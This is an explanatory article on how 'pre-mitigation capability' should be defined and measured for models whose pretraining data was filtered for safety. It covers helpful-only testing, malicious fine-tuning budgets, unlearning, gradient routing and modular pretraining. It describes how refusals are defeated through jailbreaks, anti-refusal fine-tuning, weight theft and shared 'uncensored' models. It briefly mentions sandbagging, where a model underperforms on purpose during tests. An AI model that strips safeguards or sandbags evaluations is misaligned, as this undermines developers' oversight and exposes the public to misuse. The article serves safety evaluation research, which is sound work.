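# Pre-mitigation capability when safeguards are built into pretraining

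## Background: measuring a model before its safeguards are applied

Pre-mitigation capability is what an AI model can do before its developer applies safeguards, also called mitigations, to reduce the risk of harm. Companies that build the most capable models measure it in areas where misuse could do the most harm, such as biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and use the result to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI included the term in its first safety framework in 2023. The term works well enough for safeguards added to a finished model, but much less well for training-data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the text before the model learns from it.

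### Making a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, that training adjusts. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect text and other data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and unwanted content. In the next stage, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. A text model practises predicting what comes next, and each error shifts its weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the network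 has learned grammar, programming, a good deal of chemistry and much else that nobody set out to teach it. Developers call the result a base model.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward or penalise its outputs based on human preferences or automatic checks on mathematics and code. Roughly speaking, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training shapes how the model uses it, although post-training has accounted for a growing share of recent gains in ability.

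The developer then builds a system around the model. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The developer may let users reach the model only through its own servers, often through an application programming interface (API), or may publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights, called open-weight release, is irreversible. The same experts estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer is unlikely to pretrain a model twice just to measure the effect of one choice.

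### Where safeguards can enter

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual tools in its report on mitigations, which are keyword lists and classifiers. Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories, and here they spot documents on weapons or methods of attack. Filtering is meant to constrain the emergence of a hazardous capability, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts it, and a capability that never forms doesn't have to be suppressed later.

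Research on pathogens can help people design vaccines or make a pathogen worse, so filtering out all of it leaves a model much less useful to medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that training sets are so large that developers struggle to find every harmful passage. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless parts, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training.

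Unlearning has a similar aim, but the developer trains the model again to erase the knowledge after the model has acquired it. This avoids a new pretraining run, but the erasure may not last. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can restore the knowledge, and the model may also infer it from related facts that remain.

During post-training, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods of this kind change surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo them. A model that refuses to explain a synthesis route may therefore still be able to explain it.

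Other safeguards leave the model's weights unchanged, so developers can remove and restore them without altering the model. Developers can run classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers to block a reply, end a session or alert a human reviewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats such classifiers as an extra layer on top of the model's own refusals. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's training, tests and safeguards.) Developers can also limit access by checking identities, admitting users in stages or reserving some functions for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

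Most developers use several layers of safeguards at once. Open-weight release removes some of them, because a person who runs the model on a private machine can skip the developer's classifiers and has no account for the developer to suspend. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the burden of safeguarding the model then shifts to pretraining and to the wider community of people who host and adapt models. Much of the interest in filtering pretraining data comes from this problem.

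### The logic of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for managing the most serious risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The details vary considerably, but under most frameworks the company first tests what a model can do, then decides what safeguards it needs.

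Developers start with threat modelling. They work with specialists, such as virologists, to identify how a catastrophe might happen and what an AI model would have to contribute to it. From this they name a dangerous capability and set a capability threshold, the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make and use a biological weapon. The developer then tests the model. A model below the threshold needs no special protection against that threat. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk (the "residual risk") is low enough to proceed. Testing capability first avoids imposing strict safeguards, which cost money and block some legitimate work, on a model that could not do the harm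 anyway.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows this order closely. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had experts try to plan attacks with the model's help and also ran automated tests. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score that would indicate notable ability on two long virology tasks, and the model exceeded it on both. Anthropic still found it hard to be fully confident about whether the model had crossed the capability threshold, and treated it as if it had. The corresponding protections included real-time classifiers, access controls, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, Anthropic judged the remaining risk of catastrophe to be low but not negligible.

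Reaching a threshold can also impose duties before release. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, which required safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the weights and monitored the model's work, among other steps.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common ways for developers to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. It can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. It can also simulate a large part of an attack, with some novices using the model and others working without it, and compare how far each group gets. Comparison with an older model takes the fewest resources, and it relies on the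 fact that general scientific ability tends to rise together with ability in the dangerous specialities. Data filtering is meant to break that link, so a good general score is weaker evidence of danger in a filtered model than in an unfiltered one.

The result of any test depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. They may improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it reason for longer or fine-tune it on the task. Testers try to match what the relevant adversary could realistically do. A lone amateur will copy tricks from the internet, whereas a well-funded group could retrain the model. Testers also leave some margin, because users often find better techniques within months of a release. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model had a bad prompt, refused to answer, or underperformed on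 purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Why testers take refusals away

Refusals are the most common reason for a misleadingly low score. A model that declines every question about nerve agents will fail a test of chemical weapons knowledge, however much it knows. The score is misleading because refusals are not dependable, so an attacker may get answers where the tester got refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a few ways attackers can get around them.

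One way around a model's safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusal training. Developers patch the jailbreaks they know about, but people keep finding others. Another way is fine-tuning. Some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data, and researchers have repeatedly gotten harmful examples past the checks on these services. Theft of the weights is rarer but worse, because the thief escapes the classifiers and access controls on the company's servers and can train away any refusals left in the model. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, without stealing it.

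Testers therefore work with a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. (Some companies say "low-refusal" instead, a term Bowen and colleagues criticise because it doesn't specify how often the model still refuses.) Anthropic used one for much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1 because refusals had been lowering the scores. The method has flaws. Anthropic's helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. Bowen and colleagues point to an older case in which models that Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused persistently.

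Even a careful test of a helpful-only model gives only a lower bound on its capabilities, since someone may later find a better way to elicit them. It is still the best available estimate of what happens if the safeguards fail, which makes it important for deciding how to release the model. Bowen and colleagues distinguish three cases. A model that shows no dangerous capability even without refusals is probably safe to offer through an API and to publish as open weights, because an attacker who breaks its safeguards gains nothing useful. If the model is dangerous but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to offer it through an API, with tight security around the weights, but should not publish them. If it is dangerous and refuses unreliably, the developer should not deploy it in any form until the safeguards improve. In safety engineering, an inability argument claims that the model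 could not cause the harm even if it tried. A company that can make this argument convincingly needs to prove much less about its other defences.

### A safeguard with nothing before it

Pre-mitigation testing assumes that the developer adds safeguards after the model has gained the capability, and that testers can remove them. Both assumptions hold for most safeguards. Testers can switch off a classifier, and access limits do not apply to the developer's own staff. A developer that uses unlearning can keep a copy of the earlier weights and test that.

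Even with refusal training, there may be no earlier "pre-mitigation" version to test, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same run. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their solution is to make such a version specially for the tests. This is practical because the base model still exists with its knowledge intact, and post-training a second version takes far less computing than pretraining did.

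This remedy fails for data filtering because a filtered model has no earlier, unfiltered state to test. The filter shaped every version of the model, including the base model, so the model is still filtered after testers remove the refusals and switch off the classifiers. Its score already reflects a safeguard, yet the framework uses that score to determine whether safeguards are needed. If the score falls below the threshold, the developer may not have to add further protection, and may never have to show how well the filter would withstand an attacker. Producing an unfiltered version for comparison would require another expensive pretraining run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the same expense when filtering fails, since a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run and then have to start from scratch. "Before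 mitigation" could mean the filtered model itself, what an attacker could get out of it with some effort, or the model that the same recipe would have produced without the filter, and a single model could fall below a threshold on one reading and above it on another.

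## Three things the term can mean for a filtered model

Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations applied, "meaning it does not refuse any user queries". For most models the two conditions are equivalent, but a filtered model can answer every query and still be the product of a safeguard. The mitigations that Bowen and colleagues list, such as reinforcement learning and filters on inputs and outputs, all come after pretraining.

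A hypothetical developer filters dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, trains a model, teaches it to refuse harmful requests and publishes the weights. The developer scores biological weapons ability from 0 to 100, and its framework requires stronger safeguards at 60. An attacker can spend either $1,000 or $1 million fine-tuning the model on dangerous biology.

| What the developer tests | Score | 60 or more? |
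| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered model, refusals on | 5 | No |
| Filtered model, refusals removed | 45 | No |
| Filtered model after cheap fine-tuning | 52 | No |
| Filtered model after expensive fine-tuning | 68 | Yes |
| Same recipe without the data filter, refusals removed | 72 | Yes |

The score of 5 isn't the pre-mitigation capability, since a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Each of the other scores could reasonably be called the pre-mitigation capability. The possible readings have no standard names, so the labels below are this reference's own.

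Write S(M) for the score of a model M when testers prompt it well. Let F be the released filtered model, and F₀ the same model without its refusals and external filters. Let G be the unfiltered counterpart, which is the model that the same recipe would have produced without the data filter, also with no refusals. Then:

- As-trained capability is A = S(F₀), what the filtered model can do once testers take away refusals and external filters. Here A = 45.
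- Recoverable capability is R(b) = max S(m(F)), where the maximum runs over every method m that costs at most b. It is the best score that an attacker with budget b could get out of the released model, whether by prompting or by retraining it. Here R($1,000) = 52 and R($1 million) = 68.
- The capability of the unfiltered counterpart is U = S(G). Here U = 72.

The model's as-trained capability is 15 points below the threshold, and its counterpart's capability is 12 points above it. Whether its recoverable capability reaches the threshold depends on the attacker's budget, b. An attacker with $1,000 can't reach 60, but one with $1 million can. R(b) never falls as b rises, because a richer attacker can still use the cheaper methods, so the score must cross 60 somewhere between those two budgets, though the developer's tests don't show where. The capability would be within reach of a great many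 people if the crossing were at $5,000, but not if it were at $900,000.

### As-trained capability

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers mostly needs to know what a user could do after getting past the model's refusals. Reading A describes this situation well, because such a user can change the prompt but not the weights. It is also the easiest reading to measure. Testers need a helpful-only version of the filtered model, and many developers already make such versions of their unfiltered models.

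Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) offers philosophical support for this reading as well. It identifies a language model with its architecture and weights, and treats prompts, sampling settings and external filters as background conditions. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery likewise keeps that ability when the light is poor. Roughly, on this account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. A refusal isn't an attempt, so it doesn't count against the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. By this standard, the 45 belongs to the filtered model, while the 68 and the 72 belong to two other models.

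This distinction is hard to maintain because developers usually remove refusals by changing the weights too. Harding and Sharadin also regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests should count as part of the model. If evaluators routinely fine-tune a model while testing it, its exact weights are no longer fixed, and there is a stronger case for treating the score after fine-tuning as the model's own.

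One way to decide how much retraining still tests the same capability is to ask whether the training brings out an existing ability or adds a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws this distinction using "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in that set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The limit on budgets matters because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce even a correct laboratory protocol that it never learned.

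Their mathematics shows why some kinds of training mostly elicit. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best achievable new probability q(y) is proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities the model already assigns to answers. If the correct answer starts out a million times less likely than a common wrong one, it overtakes the wrong one only if its reward is higher by more than β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. An attacker may be able to use a suitable reward to amplify a correct answer that the filter left rare but reachable. But if the filter drove its probability close to zero, there is almost nothing to multiply, and the attacker has to bring in the information from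 outside.

The 45 could come from either kind of model, which is the main way that as-trained capability misleads. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can start from identical scores. They propose telling them apart by how much usable information fine-tuning writes into the model. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss, which is its surprise at the correct answer in bits. From each of these one subtracts L, the average surprise that remains on new examples once training is over. The sum is the excess description length:

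EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − L).

On a test with four options, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose fine-tuning eventually lowers this to 0.5. If the loss drops to 0.5 after ten examples, the model has absorbed about 15 bits at most, which is far too little to contain much virology, so it probably knew the subject already. If the loss instead falls steadily over 10,000 examples, the total is about 7,500 bits, which looks more like teaching. Donoway and colleagues develop the idea through proofs and toy models, so it is better taken as a way of thinking about the problem than as a ready-made test for a filtered model. The practical point is that a latent capability may be easy to bring out even for an attacker with few resources, while adding an absent one takes more resources, in a more predictable amount.

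As-trained capability also depends on what the testers let the model look up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that filtered models can use dangerous information when it is in the prompt. A model with web search may therefore score well above 45 without any change to its weights. It is debatable whether this counts as the model's capability or the search engine's, and A is hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say whether the model had search.

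### Recoverable capability

If an attacker has the weights, through open release or theft, the 45 is only a starting point. To estimate R(b), a developer needs people to play the attacker, with realistic data, computing power and time. Those people must be willing to build a model more dangerous than the one they are testing, and to keep it secure.

The definition takes a maximum over every method within the attacker's budget, but testers try only a few, so their best score is a lower bound on R(b). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should try fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

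*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit budget. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the team attacked it as an adversary might who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect dangerous data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They first used anti-refusal training, which rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. The score after that step alone is close to A. They then used domain-specific training, which is meant to improve the model at biology or hacking and moves the score along the R(b) curve. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning and didn't try continuing the model's pretraining on biology text, so a different use of the same money might have achieved more.

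O'Brien and colleagues tested a much smaller attack. They fine-tuned their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. That took 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. Both teams describe their work as testing a model against malicious fine-tuning, but their budgets differ enormously, so a claim that a filter "resists fine-tuning" means little without a stated budget b.

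A single sum of money is also a simplification, because data and skill can be harder to get than computing power. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, so a novice with $1 million might not reach 68.

An attacker can also benefit from a budget b that someone else spent. If a skilled group spends $1 million on the invented model and posts the result online, the next person can download a model that scores 68 for almost nothing. R($1,000) then rises from 52 to 68, although the original release hasn't changed. This is a realistic worry because people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. For open weights, the relevant budget may be that of the most capable group willing to share its work, which could be much larger than that of the person who eventually causes the harm.

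### An attacker with no spending limit

Without a cap on b, recoverable capability no longer measures anything about the release. An attacker with more money could train the filtered model on everything the filter removed, then on material that was never in the original collection, which could push the score past the counterpart's 72. With even more money, the attacker could discard the released weights and pretrain a new model. If it costs $300 million to pretrain a model that scores 72, then R($300 million) is at least 72 for every model, including one that has learned nothing, and every model would be over the threshold.

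Somebody has to choose a cap, and the choice will be partly arbitrary. Wallace and colleagues exclude the extreme case by assuming an adversary who lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model of similar quality from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways" in which a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. That is sensible, but two developers could disagree by a factor of a thousand about what is reasonable and feasible.

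The European Commission's AI guidelines contain a threshold that might serve as a cap, although they aren't binding and their purpose is to decide who has to do the documentation. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that a company modifying somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. One could apply the same threshold to an attacker and treat anything beyond a third as building a new model. However, the rule covers only downstream companies, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much computing it takes.

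A third is also far more than an attacker may need to teach a model one narrow subject. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, and a third of that is about 183 billion, roughly 600 times what they used in their attack. As a cap, the rule would exclude little except absurdly large amounts of training.

Another approach is to measure, for each budget, how much better an attacker would do by starting from the filtered model than from the best other model available, or from scratch. This handles the unlimited budget, because the released model provides no advantage to an attacker who can afford to start from scratch. Wallace and colleagues made part of this comparison by testing their fine-tuned gpt-oss against three open-weight rivals. However, they didn't fine-tune the rivals, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with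 those models. The result also depends on what other companies have released, so weights that looked dangerous could look harmless a month later.

### The unfiltered counterpart

U is the most literal reading of "before mitigation". It measures what a developer's recipe would produce if the filter were missing or failed completely, and it is the only reading that shows the filter's effect. In the example, the filter lowered the score by 27 points, from 72 to 45. Without the 72, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model scored 45 because of the filter or because it was weak at biology anyway.

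G may not exist, because making it takes a second pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues did train an unfiltered baseline alongside their filtered models, but each model had only 6.9 billion weights.

Even "the same recipe without the filter" leaves some choices open. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining filter removed 8.42% of the documents. They still trained every model on 550 billion tokens by having the filtered models go slightly more than once through the remaining text, though they could have trained those models on less. In one version, they also replaced some of the removed documents with other scientific text to keep the amount of science similar. Each choice slightly changes the comparison between the filtered model and its counterpart, and some of the difference in scores could come from the replacement text.

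A developer that can't afford the second run can try to estimate U from smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, with and without a filter on medical text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small are too weak to be tested on those subjects. They drew a curve showing how the unfiltered models' ability to predict medical text varied with the computing power used to train them. For each filtered model, they used the curve to estimate how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. The gap is the ratio of the filtered model's computing power to that estimate, and it was more than 7,000 for their largest models under the most effective filter. The ratio grew with model size, so a developer that measured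 it on small models and assumed it stayed constant would underestimate U.

The other option is to use an existing model as a stand-in for the unfiltered one. Wallace and colleagues did this to estimate how much the reduction in biology data had affected gpt-oss, because they had no unfiltered version of it. They used o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which had similar scores on general tests but had not had its biology data reduced in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and compared the two on biology. This is much cheaper than pretraining a counterpart, but the models may differ in other ways that affect biology scores, and the comparison can't separate those differences from the effect of the data.

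U can also misrepresent the danger, because no attacker can steal or misuse a model that was never built. If a far better filter held the score to 46 against any attack costing less than $100 million, U would still be 72, and a developer that looked only at U would get no credit for the improvement. U can understate the danger too. If the recipe were weaker and U were only 55, an attacker might still fine-tune the filtered model past 60 with material that neither training set contained.

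### Why refusal training hid the difference

Now suppose the same developer doesn't filter its data and relies on refusal training alone. The released model still scores 5. Once testers remove the refusals, it scores 72, so A = 72. Because there was no data filter to leave out, F₀ and G are the same model, and U = 72 as well.

Recoverable capability reaches the same level with little extra work. An attacker who can strip out the refusals has a model that scores about 72, and doesn't have to teach it any biology. Wallace and colleagues found this step fairly easy on gpt-oss. Mild tuning brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining the model's performance on general benchmarks.

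For the unfiltered model, R(b) equals the other two only while b is large enough to remove refusals but too small to teach the model much. With $1 million to spend on biology training, an attacker could probably push that model above 72 too. The extra points wouldn't matter in this example, since 72 is already over the threshold. They would matter for an open-weight model at 55, where the choice between A and R(b) was important even before anybody filtered data. But for a model behind an API, protected by refusals that a clever prompt might defeat, a developer could remove the refusals, run the tests and call the result "pre-mitigation capability" without having to say which of the three it meant.

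## When a choice about training counts as a mitigation

Anyone estimating the capability of an unfiltered counterpart must first decide which training choices were safeguards. This is hard because every model lacks some data. Developers leave out text that is badly written, duplicated or expensive to license, and each omission changes what the model can do. For example, Rathi and Radford trained their models on a selection of educational web pages because, in early experiments, even models with 1.8 billion weights did poorly on medical tests after training on a broader web collection. This ordinary choice of dataset changed the models' medical capability before the researchers filtered out any medical text.

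### Four candidate tests

There are at least four ways to separate a safeguard from an ordinary design choice:

- **Purpose:** the developer made the choice in order to reduce the risk of harm.
- **Timing:** the developer applied the measure after the model had acquired its abilities.
- **Separability:** testers can take the measure off the finished model and leave the rest working as before.
- **Existing alternative:** a version of the model without the measure exists, so testers can examine it.

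The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) defines mitigations by their goal of reducing severe harms, and lists data filtering, unlearning and distillation among them. It also follows the usual order of safety frameworks, in which mitigations come after the capability assessment. Filtering pretraining data fits the definition but not the order, because it happens before there is a trained model to assess.

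The table shows how the tests classify some hard cases. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training.

| Case | Purpose | Timing | Separability | Existing alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons papers removed on purpose | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Same papers missing because of a paywall | No | No | No | No |
| Quality filter happens to remove them | No | No | No | Rarely |
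| Narrow model never meant to know biology | No | No | No | No |
| Unlearning after pretraining | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the developer kept the earlier checkpoint |
| Dangerous subject confined to removable weights | Yes | Partly | Yes, until deletion | Yes, if the developer kept a full copy |
| Model distilled from one that refuses | Sometimes | No | Refusals only | Rarely |

### The same papers, missing for different reasons

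Deliberate removal is the easiest case for the purpose test. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents to keep their language models from learning about biological threats. Evo 2's developers likewise left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data, which contained about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

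The existing-alternative test gives a less stable answer. O'Brien and colleagues' filter passes because they also trained an unfiltered baseline. The same filter would fail if a company used it on a much larger model and couldn't afford a second, unfiltered run.

Now suppose the weapons papers are missing because the developer never paid for the journals. The closest real case may be the model in *Protein Set Transformer*, which was trained on viral proteins. Only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans, and its developers cite this as one reason to think it poses little biosecurity risk. They don't describe removing human viruses for safety. The scarcity reduces the risk much as a filter would, but it fails the purpose test.

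A quality filter can remove weapons papers by accident, perhaps because old scanned reports are full of garbled characters. Safety filters, in turn, remove plenty of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology had a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of the target documents, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets.

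A developer can also have mixed motives. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from a model's Wikipedia training data and trained for the same number of steps, the model got better at predicting text on general subjects, because more of its training covered them. A developer could want both that improvement and the safety benefit. It isn't obvious how much of each motive the purpose test requires.

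Narrow models are the strongest argument for considering a developer's purpose in making a training choice. HyenaDNA, one of the models examined in *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026), was trained on the human genome and has a vocabulary of five letters, so it can't explain how to make a nerve agent. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model entirely on children's stories, and that model presumably can't either. Nobody would call these limits safeguards, or ask what the models could have done if their developers had added chemistry texts to the training data. Yet the timing and separability tests put these models in the same category as one whose developer removed every weapons paper it could find.

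### Identical weights, different answers

A more serious problem with the purpose test is that it can treat two identical models differently. Suppose two companies train on the same documents, in the same order, from the same random starting weights. Company A removed a set of weapons papers for safety, while Company B never had them because they were behind a paywall. If the computations match exactly, both companies end up with the same final weights.

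In the previous section's invented example, the filtered model scored 45 without refusals, its unfiltered counterpart scored 72, and the framework's threshold was 60. If purpose decides what counts as a mitigation, and "before" means without any mitigation, Company A needs stronger safeguards because its pre-mitigation capability is 72, while Company B doesn't because its is 45. But an attacker could do exactly the same things with either company's stolen weights. Pre-mitigation capability in this sense depends partly on the company's history, so it can't measure how dangerous the weights are.

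It would also create some bad incentives. Company A could avoid the higher score by describing its filter as a quality filter, or by never collecting the papers. A company that openly filtered its data for safety would face stricter requirements than one that never thought about the subject.

The existing-alternative test has a similar flaw, because a company could change the result by deleting an old checkpoint. That change would be partly justified, since a thief could steal a checkpoint with dangerous knowledge. But deleting it doesn't make the released model any safer, and the company loses its best evidence of what the safeguard achieved.

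### Before, during and after pretraining

Classifying a choice by when it was made avoids questions about motive, but it requires a clear boundary between a model acquiring abilities and a developer limiting them. Pretraining itself has stages. O'Brien and colleagues finished pretraining with 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialised text, and they filtered that material separately.

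*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) moved measures normally used in post-training into pretraining. The team turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines to help, rewrote other pages to explain the risks, and inserted warning tags beside unsafe passages. Together with filtering, these changes reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Under the timing test, the refusal conversations are not a mitigation, but they would have been if the team had used them in post-training instead.

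What a measure removes seems to matter more than when the developer applied it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist attack better than the unfiltered ones. They suspect filtering works well against precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of documents, but less well against general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. The timing test doesn't distinguish between filtering aimed at knowledge and filtering aimed at tendencies.

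Unlearning falls clearly after pretraining, but it fails the separability test, because testers can't lift it off the finished model without retraining.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that models can have nearly the same as-trained capability but very different recoverable capability. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly the same, on Korean text as well as English. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

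Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and the two models are the student and the teacher. Lee and colleagues used it to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first damage the unlearned model's weights, then train it to imitate its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0, nothing changes. At α = 1 and β = 1, the developer discards the old weights and starts again from a random network. In between, a higher α generally made the lost ability harder to recover and took more computing to repair the model. At its strongest setting, in tests on language and arithmetic, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing.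 No particular value of α marks the point where modifying an old model becomes making a new one, so any boundary for the timing test would be arbitrary.

### Subjects confined to removable weights

A developer can also train a model so that its knowledge of a dangerous subject can be removed later. Normally, each training example can adjust weights throughout the network. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which blocks or weakens some of these adjustments so that examples on a chosen subject mainly change a chosen group of weights. After training, the developer deletes that group, usually by setting its weights to zero.

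Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the training text into three groups:

- For text labelled as belonging to the dangerous subject, the whole network processes the text, but only the designated weights change.
- For text confidently labelled as something else, the designated weights are switched off and the others change. This trains the network to manage without them.
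- For unlabelled or uncertain text, training proceeds as usual.

They tried this on a model with 254 million weights, using Wikipedia's biology articles as the subject to remove. In each block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology text, the same number as a model trained without biology or related subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method took only 50.

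The tests give mixed results for this method. The developer confines the subject to part of the model during pretraining and deletes that part afterwards, so the timing test gives a different answer for each step. The result of the separability test depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps the full model can compare it with the reduced one, but a member of the public who downloads only the reduced model does not have the deleted part to put back.

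Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea further by adding a separate module for each restricted subject. In each layer that contains modules, the output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ × Eᵢ(h_in),

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core module is always on. They trained a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Raising a module's strength gradually from 0 to 1 restored its subject up to the level of an ordinary model, with no change in general performance. In further experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, the versions with modules off stayed close to models trained on filtered data.

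A developer could test the model with every module on to get a reasonable estimate of the unfiltered counterpart's capability without paying for another pretraining run. It would be only an estimate, because the modular model is designed differently from an ordinary one. Roland and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted text, and they don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation.

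The separation isn't perfect either. In the 800-million-weight model, about half the batches of restricted text also updated the core. In an earlier experiment on virology, Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the designated weights initially damaged the model's predictions of general educational text more than those of virology text. They had to train the model briefly on general text to repair the damage. Removable weights can pass the separability test in principle and still hold much that the developer wanted to keep.

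### A model distilled from one that refuses

If a teacher model refuses wherever it could have explained a nerve agent, a student trained on its outputs from random weights may learn to refuse without learning any of the chemistry. Testers could then remove the refusals and find that the student knows very little about nerve agents, because removing refusals would not teach it the chemistry.

This depends heavily on the student's starting point and the rest of its training data. Lee and colleagues' evidence comes from teachers that had undergone unlearning rather than refusal training. A student that had already undergone ordinary pretraining would keep what it learned from it. Distillation could even make that student less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's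 existing refusals.

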